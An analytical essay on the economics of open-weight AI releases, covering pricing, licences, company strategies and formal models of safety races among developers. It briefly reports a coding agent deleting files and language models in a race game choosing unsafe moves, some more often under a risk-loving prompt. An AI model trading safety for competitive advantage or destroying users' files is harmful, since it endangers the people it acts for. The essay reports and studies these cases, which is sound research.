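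Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, but its gross margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4% and it lost about 2.07 billion yuan. Zhipu attributed the lower margin to its shift from installing models on customers' computers to selling access online, a business it was still building up. The Huxiu article that cites Rhodium puts more weight on the customers, because many Chinese buyers are manufacturers and wholesalers, which gain less from AI than American software and finance companies do and are less willing to pay for it.

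Price competition adds to the pressure. DeepSeek cut its prices again on 10 September, as TMTPost's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* reported. A closed developer could also have cut prices, so cheap rivals would be a problem for Zhipu and MiniMax even if nobody published weights. But published weights make it harder for prices to rise again, because DeepSeek can't stop other hosts from selling its existing models cheaply.

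### Is open-source software a good precedent?

Taboga argues that free software mostly moved profits elsewhere, although software companies in the 1990s feared it would eliminate them. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for databases and cloud computing that companies could still charge for. Microsoft was openly hostile to the free operating system Linux but later supported it on its cloud, and Amazon built a business on open software it didn't own. Organisations with skilled engineers used free software directly, while many others paid for a complete system with technical support. Microsoft's sale of K3 through Fireworks follows the same pattern.

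The comparison with open software fails because the two are funded differently. Volunteers and many companies can each improve a small part of Linux, so the project can survive the loss of a sponsor. A frontier model requires an expensive training run, so if Moonshot stopped publishing models, outsiders could keep adapting K3 but would struggle to pay for a successor. Every request to K3 also uses scarce chips, whereas an ordinary program can often serve another user for almost nothing. Owners of computing capacity are therefore in a stronger position with open models than they were with open software. Even in software, as Taboga acknowledges, companies whose main product became free could lose heavily while the rest of the industry grew.

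Android may be a closer precedent, since Google pays to develop it and earns its money elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues credit Android with making smartphones available from many manufacturers and somewhat limiting iPhone prices. But few companies have entered the market for smartphone operating systems, despite Android's nominally open licence, and Google has at times tightened its control over Android.

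### Do cloud and chip companies take the profit instead?

If profits move to infrastructure, open release could weaken model developers while strengthening cloud and chip companies, some of which are already among the world's largest. Most customers still need a host for a model as large as K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*.

The main reply is that customers can change hosts. A customer who moves K3 to another host keeps the same weights, so they don't have to test a different model as they would when moving from Claude to K3. Many hosts also accept requests in the same format, so little code has to change. A host that raises its prices therefore risks losing customers quickly. Microsoft faces less of this risk when a customer also relies on it for billing, security and data storage, because leaving would disrupt all of them.

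Having several hosts to choose from has done little to lower K3's price. Most of the providers Willison found on the first day charged the same as Moonshot, and in November DeepInfra was only about 5% cheaper. High running costs may explain some of this, and so may the licence. Companies that use K3 only internally pay nothing, but a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any twelve months. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, almost every cloud provider selling models exceeds that threshold.

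Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). If a host's running cost is c and it gives the developer a share s of its revenue, the lowest price p at which it breaks even is

p = c / (1 − s)

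In the example at the start of this section, a 30% share raises the lowest price from $3 to about $4.29, of which the developer receives $1.29. Hosts can still undercut one another down to that price, but the developer recovers part of the profit it gave up by publishing. The talks were at an early stage in August, and the companies still had to agree on terms including how to audit token counts, since each cloud provider would count the tokens on which it owed money.

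Changing hosts gives customers little bargaining power over chipmakers, because hosts buy chips from a small number of suppliers. Public weights could eventually help there too, since a host can adapt a downloaded model to another company's chips without waiting for the developer. Gordon reports that DeepSeek V4 can run on Huawei's processors and that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Taboga expects more downward pressure on the price of serving models if Chinese chipmakers can compete at scale.

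Azoulay and colleagues would rather have governments widen access to the scarce assets directly. For instance, research funders could negotiate large computing deals with the leading companies and distribute the capacity as credits to universities and others.

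## Why do companies release their models, and when do they stop?

A company that publishes a model's weights lets other hosts sell the model and lets competitors build on it. This makes commercial sense if the release helps the company earn more elsewhere, or if it had little chance of selling the model anyway. Those conditions can change within months, and Meta and Alibaba have each changed course more than once since 2025.

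### What a company gains by publishing

Cloud companies have the simplest motive, since anyone who uses a large open-weight model needs computers to run it. Amazon hosts Ergo itself and is previewing a "Turbo" mode on its own Trainium chips. Millward reports that Turbo can produce 2,200 output tokens per second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard version. Customers can take Ergo to another host, but they would lose access to Amazon's chips. Amazon's own explanation is that customers particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Amazon also plans to tune other companies' models for Trainium, so it can profit from free models whoever trains them.

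Alibaba similarly publishes Qwen3-32B under a permissive licence and charges customers to fine-tune and run the model on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). IBM does much the same with its Granite models.

A free model can also weaken a rival's paid product. Companies rarely announce this aim, so the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Meta had the clearest opportunity. It earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it lost few sales by publishing Llama, which gave OpenAI's customers a free alternative. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that publishing models didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them wasn't its business. But Jamison and Yu summarise his main stated purpose as expanding Meta's market share and building an ecosystem around its models.

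A model's ecosystem is the outside developers who fine-tune it, build tools for it and find its weaknesses. Jamison and Yu used data from Hugging Face to try to estimate what this ecosystem is worth to the model's owner. In their preliminary results, the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half its cost. They attribute the rest to what owners learn from outside developers, which improves the next model and attracts more users to it.

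That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that companies made good choices about how open to be. Jamison and Yu set the cost of openness to match the choices companies made, then treated whatever the immediate benefits couldn't explain as future value. This method would also count the effects of prestige, government encouragement and misjudgement as future value.

Finally, a company that is behind gives up less by publishing, because few customers will pay for its model when a better one is on sale. Baidu is a plausible example. It switched from closed models to open ones in 2025, the year DeepSeek published R1. Jamison and Yu also cite a 2025 study by Habibi, which found that the incentive to publish may decline as a model approaches the frontier. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that developers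 kept more components closed in higher-performing models. If these findings are right, a company that publishes to catch up may stop once it has caught up.

### The Chinese government's interest

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for spreading AI through the economy. It called for open-source projects with international influence and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff assessments. Free models serve the plan's domestic and international aims, since they speed up adoption at home and give foreign companies a reason to build on Chinese technology. Some American analysts think this is working. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

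None of this shows that officials told DeepSeek or Moonshot to publish. Both had commercial reasons, because foreign customers who won't send data to a server in China can still run a Chinese model on their own machines. Official support may also have limits. Beijing reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which would make sense if it came to value keeping an advantage more than gaining users.

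### A theory of when to open and when to close

Xu and colleagues (revised November 2026) study the choice mathematically, imagining three companies over two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its model, and an application maker adapts that model into a product. In the second period an entrant offers a competing model, and the application maker decides whether to switch.

The incumbent chooses a fee per unit of use, w, and a level of openness, η. Openness here covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as published weights, so even a closed model can have some. The application maker earns θ per unit of use and keeps θ − w after paying the fee. It then chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. Xu and colleagues scale the units so that Q is also the quality of the product and the amount people use it. The cost of adapting a model depends on the period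 and on whose model it is:

- First period, incumbent's model: cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)
- Second period, staying with the incumbent: cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- Second period, switching to the entrant: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + ηₑ)]

The constant c scales all three costs, and η₂ and ηₑ are the two developers' openness in the second period. Openness always makes a developer's current model cheaper to adapt. The application maker also learns about the incumbent's model by using it, and k measures how much this experience reduces the cost of staying with it.

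But the incumbent's first-period openness, η₁, also reduces switching costs, because public tools and designs can be useful with the entrant's model. For example, a fine-tuning tool described in Qwen's documentation also supports a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

In the second period both developers choose maximum openness, since they have no later competitor to worry about. Xu and colleagues fix the entrant's fee at a low level, and the incumbent has to match it or lose the customer. The costs of staying and switching then differ only in the terms 1 + kQ₁ and 1 + η₁, so the application maker stays if

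kQ₁ ≥ η₁

It stays if its experience with the incumbent's model saves at least as much as the incumbent's public information would save with the entrant's model.

The incumbent can charge a high or low fee in the first period. This leaves three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, the incumbent charges the high fee with full openness and accepts losing the customer. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but limits openness enough to keep the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the customer uses the model more, learns more about it and stays despite greater openness.

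### The three strategies in numbers

In one of the paper's examples, θ is 5, c is 1, the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5. The application maker's best first-period effort is

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c

When k is 0.1, Harvest gives Q₁ = 2.5 × 2.5 / 2 = 3.125, and the incumbent earns 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81. To keep the customer at the same fee, it would have to cut openness to 0.14. The resulting drop in first-period use would leave it with only 6.79 over both periods, so it is better off letting the customer go.

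The highest openness that keeps the customer is k(θ − w₁) / [2c − k(θ − w₁)]. This is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33, when k is 0.2 and the fee is high, and 1.17 / 0.83, or about 1.41, when k is 0.26 and the fee is low.

| Learning strength k | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Second-period model | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Entrant's | 7.81 |
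| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Incumbent's | 7.92 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Incumbent's | 9.49 |

The incumbent moves from Harvest to Defend when k passes 0.192, and from Defend to Dominate when k passes 0.237. Openness therefore drops sharply and later recovers most of the way. A company may close its models because keeping customers has become worthwhile, then open them again once customers are attached enough to stay anyway.

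### How compulsory openness can backfire

Suppose k is 0.26 and a government makes full openness compulsory. The incumbent can no longer keep the customer, because even at the low fee kQ₁ would be 0.26 × 5.625, or about 1.46, just short of the required 1.5. With no second-period business to protect, the incumbent raises its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5.

| | Incumbent chooses openness | Full openness compulsory |
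|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period use | 5.42 | 3.13 |
| Second-period use | 13.55 | 14.06 |
| Incumbent's profit | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Entrant's profit | 0 | 7.0 |
| Application maker's profit | 42.7 | 35.5 |
| Benefit to users | 106.6 | 103.8 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

Everyone except the entrant loses. Second-period use rises slightly because the entrant's model is now cheaper to adapt, but this doesn't make up for the fall in first-period use. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

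In this example the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. For larger values the incumbent can keep the customer at full openness by charging the low fee, so the rule has no effect. For smaller values the rule either changes nothing or raises welfare. When k is 0.2, for example, it forces the incumbent to give up Defend, and welfare rises from 56.4 to 154.2.

The result also holds only if experience with one model is almost useless with another. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let first-period experience also reduce the cost of adapting the entrant's model, with a separate learning strength. The trap disappears once that second strength exceeds about 0.0048, less than a fiftieth of the k at which the trap occurs.

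Nobody has measured either number for a real application. Xu and colleagues cite research in which rewording an instruction changed which model did best, so some of what a team learns is probably specific to one model. But a team that has written tests and organised its data for Claude can surely reuse more than a fiftieth of that work with Kimi K3. Vercel's customers adopted DeepSeek quickly in 2026, which also suggests that switching is often easy. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question. Researchers would randomly assign teams different amounts of practice with one model, then measure how much work they need to adapt that model and a rival's to new tasks.

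Xu and colleagues make another assumption that matters at least as much. They leave out self-hosting and competing hosts, so only the incumbent can sell access to its model. If full openness meant publishing the weights under a permissive licence, other hosts could sell the same model, and an incumbent that raised its fee to five times the old level would lose much of its business to them.

Smaller changes can remove the loss too. In a similar example where the high fee is 2.25, adding a running cost of 0.25 per unit of use makes compulsory openness beneficial when k is 0.26. The theory is therefore weak evidence that openness rules do harm in practice, but better evidence that developers would change their prices in response to them.

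### When entry is expensive

In the basic version, the entrant enters the market whatever the incumbent does. In another extension, the incumbent commits to its second-period fee, and the entrant must then pay a fixed cost to enter. This gives the incumbent a new reason to limit openness.

With the same numbers as before, an entrant that wins the customer earns about 2.81 × (1 + η₁). If entering costs 4, the incumbent can keep it out by limiting openness to 0.42, and can then charge the high fee in both periods. When k is 0.1, this strategy, called Exclude, earns the incumbent 13.6, compared with 7.8 under Harvest. Welfare under Exclude is only about 29. Compulsory openness would let the entrant earn 7.03, enough to make entry worthwhile, and would raise welfare to about 150 after subtracting the entry cost.

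In this example, compulsory openness raises welfare when entry costs between about 2.81 and 7.03. If entry costs more, the entrant stays out anyway and the incumbent has no reason to limit openness. If it costs less, limiting openness can't make entry unprofitable, so the incumbent goes back to its original three strategies. Compulsory openness then does harm over a somewhat wider range of k, because the cost of entry reduces welfare. The case for compulsory openness is therefore strongest where an entrant could compete profitably only with the help of the incumbent's published work.

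### A rule that developers can refuse

Qiu and colleagues study a rule that developers can ignore at a price. A regulator sets a minimum openness, T, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty for falling short. One developer makes a general model, and a specialist fine-tunes it and shares the revenue. Complying is worthwhile for the developer if the penalty is at least

T × [δα₁ + α₀ − (ε + c)α₁]

α₀ is the model's original performance, and α₁ is its performance after fine-tuning, which also determines revenue. δ is the developer's share of revenue, ε is its reputational gain from openness, and c is now the cost of running the model. The expression in brackets is the developer's cost of greater openness, in lost revenue and release work, minus its reputational gain and savings on hosting.

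If the regulator requires a lot of openness but sets a small penalty, the developer pays the penalty and stays closed, so the rule only adds cost. If the required openness and the penalty are both very high, the developer may not release the model at all. A well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off when the original model is weak, because the specialist then improves it enough to increase the revenue they share. When the original model is strong, the rule mostly moves profit from the developer to the specialist.

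The openness trap can't occur here because a fully open developer earns only reputation and has no fee to raise. This resembles a developer that lets any host sell access to its model without paying for it. Xu and colleagues' incumbent can be fully open and still charge, which makes it closer to Moonshot, whose K3 licence requires large hosts to negotiate an agreement. Neither paper includes safety risks in its measure of welfare, so their results can't settle whether a dangerous model should be public.

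### What companies have done

Meta published its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights, offering it only through its own apps and a paid service. Six months later it published Muse Spark Open, which was well behind the frontier, at least in programming. In Amazon's results, it scored 56.6 on the DeepSWE test, compared with 71.3 for the closed Claude Opus 5.5.

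Alibaba kept its largest Qwen models, the Max series, closed until August 2026, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to the Korean forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). It returned to its earlier practice with the next Max model, Qwen4-Max, which launched on 16 November with closed weights, though Alibaba promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

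OpenAI has been more consistent. It published gpt-oss under a permissive licence in August 2025 and kept its flagship models closed. Alibaba now plans a similar approach for Qwen4, selling the best model and releasing smaller ones for free. The free models attract developers without replacing the product that earns the most.

The strategies that Xu and colleagues describe fit Qwen4-Max poorly. In their example, the incumbent either keeps its high fee and restricts openness, or lowers its fee and becomes more open. Alibaba restricted openness and cut its input price by 25%. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Lower running costs may partly explain the price cut, since the new model uses 71 billion weights per token and the old one used 95 billion. Xu and colleagues leave running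 costs out of the basic version of their economic model. They also assume that competing models are about equally capable, which rules out the possibility that Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max because it had become good enough to sell.

Capability can't be the whole explanation either. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro while Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, although Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 test and Qwen4-Max only 48.5. A more likely explanation is that Alibaba has its own cloud and many business customers, while Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days of launching K3. Moonshot needs other companies' computers to reach all its potential users, whereas Alibaba can serve far more users itself and so loses less by staying closed.

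### Free for small companies, negotiable for large ones

Some developers keep publishing weights but ask more of large users. The blog post *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue has to display the model's name prominently. Three months later, in the K3 licence, Moonshot asked large hosts for money instead. The post also mentions conditions on commercial use from the French developer Mistral. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its terms more permissive.

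These clauses make little difference to a start-up's decision to enter, because it starts far below the thresholds, but they matter if it succeeds. Once its product depends on the model, the developer can ask for a share of revenue, and the start-up has to accept or pay to switch. An investor who expects this will value the start-up somewhat less from the beginning. The start-up can usually keep using an older model under its original licence, but it then falls further behind competitors every month.

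### Can rivals count on the next free model?

*Open weights are quietly closing up* warns that most or all of the best open-weight developers might stop publishing within a year, leaving a handful of companies free to raise prices. Its main evidence was that Meta had closed Muse Spark and that Alibaba was offering more models first, or only, through its paid service. Since then, Meta has published Muse Spark Open, Alibaba has published one flagship and closed the next, and Amazon has released Ergo. Developers haven't generally stopped publishing so far, but given Meta's and Alibaba's records, a newcomer has little reason to count on either company to publish its next model.

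Having many suppliers helps only if they don't all stop for the same reason. Suppose five developers publish strong models and each has a 50% chance of stopping within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the same event would make all five stop, such as a government ban on releasing weights abroad, the chance could be as high as 50%. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the risk of losing them all at once is probably higher than the number of developers suggests.

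American releases now provide some insurance in case Chinese developers stop publishing. If they had stopped in early December 2026, newcomers could have kept using the Chinese models already released, but would have depended mainly on American companies for new ones. The best free American model, Amazon's Ergo, was by Raschka's measure about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's reasons for publishing seem fairly likely to last, because it earns money from hosting and wants customers for its chips. But it might put less effort into the next Ergo if it no longer had to keep up with free Chinese models.

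## Is AI development safer with few developers or with many?

Every strong model a developer publishes gives its competitors a better starting point, and some will get closer to the leading company as a result. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that this could make advanced AI more dangerous, because a leader with rivals close behind has less time to spend on safety. He was writing before companies released capable language models, and by openness he mostly meant publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. His argument applies at least as well to releasing model weights, which gives rivals a finished model.

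In Bostrom's example, a developer completes an AI system and then needs six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. If the developer has a year's lead, it can do this work and still be first, but if its lead is only two months, a less careful competitor will overtake it while it does so. Doing the work earlier may be impossible if it depends on the details of the finished system. A close race is also a problem if safety measures reduce performance, because only a developer far ahead of its rivals could use a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one and still keep its lead.

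More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is reckless. Suppose each developer near the frontier independently has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. Bostrom makes the same argument without figures and adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint.

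He also saw considerable benefits in openness. Outside experts need access to an AI system to work on its safety. They may help more with safety than with performance, because a company soon finds out if it has overestimated its system's abilities but may not if it has overestimated the system's safety. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. If developers expect to share those benefits even when a rival finishes first, they have less reason to hurry.

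Ideas published long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may reduce the eventual leader's lead only slightly. A developer could therefore publish now and stop later. But its early releases then wouldn't commit it to sharing the final system, so they would offer much less protection against monopoly. Meta and Alibaba have already shown that a company can quickly change its mind about publishing.

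### A race in which the lead determines safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the concern about close races into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by choosing a lower safety level. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

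A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

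s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing. That level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. The probability that the lead exceeds some amount d is then (1 − d/μ)ⁿ. The leader's average safety is the average of this probability over all values of d from 0 to e. When e is no greater than μ, this gives

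expected danger = 1 − [μ / (e(n + 1))] × [1 − (1 − e/μ)ⁿ⁺¹]

With e = 1, two teams and a capability range of 4, the expected danger is 23%. With five teams it is 45%, and if the range also narrows to 2, it rises to 67%.

Publishing a strong model could raise n by letting in teams that couldn't have trained such a model themselves, and it may lower μ by letting weak teams start from the same point as strong ones. But μ also depends on the technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If skipping safety work saves very little time, μ is large whatever developers publish.

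Release could also reduce enmity, because a losing team might expect to use the winner's published model. With five teams and a range of 2, enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.21 to bring the danger back to 23%, which means each team would value a rival's success at 79% of its own. That might be realistic for university groups, but it seems optimistic for companies whose investors are paying for a chance to win.

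### When extra teams or information do not add danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no one's, not even their own. The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 1.

| Capability range μ | Teams | Danger if no capability is known | Danger if teams know only their own | Danger if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
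| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When teams know only their own capability and the range of capability is 10, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in this version of the model, because strong ones expect to win anyway. Five teams are more likely than two to include a strong one, which wins safely. When the range is 2 or 4, even fairly good teams feel pressed to take risks, and extra competitors increase the danger.

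Knowing more about other teams' capabilities usually increases the danger, but not always. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1, the danger is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they also know each other's. This matters for open release because every competitor can use a published model to measure what its developer can do.

One objection to *A model of AI development*, raised in an online discussion of the paper, is that its model leaves out reputation. Carmakers fit airbags partly because buyers want them, so skipping safety has commercial costs as well as advantages. This objection is good where customers can see the failures, as when a coding agent deletes files, but weaker for an unprecedented disaster, since customers can't punish a company for it in advance. The paper also treats AI development as a race with a single finishing line, whereas AI companies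 sell a new model every few months and can recover from losing one round.

### What the 2026 models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. The paper finds that when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

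When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part. Suppose a company that stays out has a 40% chance of losing 50 in a catastrophe caused by others, an expected loss of 20. Joining raises the chance of catastrophe to 42% but also gives the company a 10% chance of winning 40. Its expected loss is then 21 − 4 = 17, so it joins even though it would prefer that no company raced.

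Giving companies more resources also reduces the risk only when there are fewer competitors than the critical number, because companies then spend enough of the extra money on safety; with more competitors, it increases the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of what open release does.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how fast companies would move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing capacity to spend on making AI more capable. Moving more slowly leaves more time for safety research, but a rival may get there first. A company accepts a month's delay only if the month reduces the cumulative danger by at least

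Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's final value. If one rule set the pace for all companies, the required reduction would be only r. Separate companies demand more because each bears only part of the danger it creates, and because speed can take the prize from somebody else. With Gan's figures, the required reduction is 5.0 percentage points of cumulative hazard for two companies, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four.

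| Arrangement | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted the model to match it rather than estimating it from data. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. So the table is better evidence about the direction of the effects than about their size, and even the direction depends on assumptions. Gan assumes that each added company brings its own computing capacity but that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each company adds a fixed amount of danger instead, companies may race less hard as their number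 grows, though the total danger still rose with every company Gan added, from one to five.

Gan's result on open release contradicts Bostrom's. If every company published its findings immediately, all of them would advance together. No company could win by hurrying, and extra research by one would bring the benefits and the dangers forward for all. The companies would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule.

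The two results differ because Gan assumes the leaders publish everything too. In practice, the leading closed developers keep their best work private while companies behind them publish weights. The followers can then catch up with one another and perhaps with the leaders, but the leaders can still win by hurrying. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with a delay, that companies keep some research to themselves, and that publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model omits.

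### Would one company's restraint spread?

Whether a small field is safer depends partly on how rivals respond when one company slows down. According to UChicago Harris, if a company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, when one of N companies slows down slightly, the others follow if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each company would be worth anyway. This threshold is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 15 for five, so restraint spreads more easily in a small field.

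Even in Gan's three-company case, one company's caution has a limited effect on the others. If one company adopts the slow pace set by the common rule, the other two reduce capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing capacity. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how companies can sustain restraint when each can respond to the other over time. In its model, two companies each continuously choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster is possible only when the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge.

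In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever AI is ahead of safety. Let a be the annual growth in profits when two evenly matched companies both develop at full speed. Keeping pace with safety is better for both than racing forever if

λ ≥ (1 − g)a

If a is 10% and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the risk must be at least 5% a year. Even a risk above that may not stop the race, because a company that speeds up alone also takes profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

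Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can conceal their newest models, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Information helps here because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can punish what they observe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where information usually adds danger, teams choose a safety level only once. Publishing weights wouldn't provide much of the information needed, because a company that wanted to cheat would hide the model it was still developing. Fudenberg and Koh's model also includes only two companies, so it can't show whether a third would break the arrangement.

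### When people and language models play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people recruited online play a simple race game. The game builds on theoretical work such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careless developers move faster but may lose everything they have earned.

The analysis covered 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and players did not know when theirs would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. The maximum probability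 was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong even at 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe in a single round, that player wins the whole prize but runs a 10% risk of losing everything, which gives an expected score of about 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. They then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their opponents. When the players were level and one had just played Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

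The evidence on the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

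The experiment supports the idea that carelessness can spread between competitors, but it can't show whether many competitors are worse than few, because each player had only one competitor. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the players' choice differed from that of a company deciding how thoroughly to test a model that could hurt other people.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of competitors, but the players were language models. In two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

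Some of the language models that played the game may not have understood it. A small Qwen model that Pham and colleagues tested separately recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. The results also depended on the prompt. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was behind, but after a prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it played Unsafe more often when it was ahead. These results are poor evidence of how company boards would behave, although they may matter more if companies hand such decisions to AI agents.

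### Does a follower months behind press the leader?

In the full-information race, an extra team can add danger only if it turns out to be the leader or the runner-up. Suppose the two strongest teams have capabilities of 3.0 and 2.6, with enmity of 1. The lead is 0.4 and the danger is 60%. Adding ten teams with a capability of 2.0 leaves the danger at 60%, because they are all weaker than the runner-up and so don't change the lead.

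Most estimates put open-weight models two to six months behind closed ones. If two closed developers are closer to each other than that, the leader feels more pressure from its closed rival than from open models. Competition between closed developers has changed their plans. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini, a closed model, passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and he moved resources from planned products to respond.

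Open-weight developers could still limit how long closed developers can pause, even if all the closed developers pause together. If they stopped for the six months in Bostrom's example, open-weight developers that kept working might catch up. But the open-weight developers might also slow down, because some of them learn from the closed developers' published research or train on their models' outputs. How much they would slow is unknown, and a long pause could depend on it.

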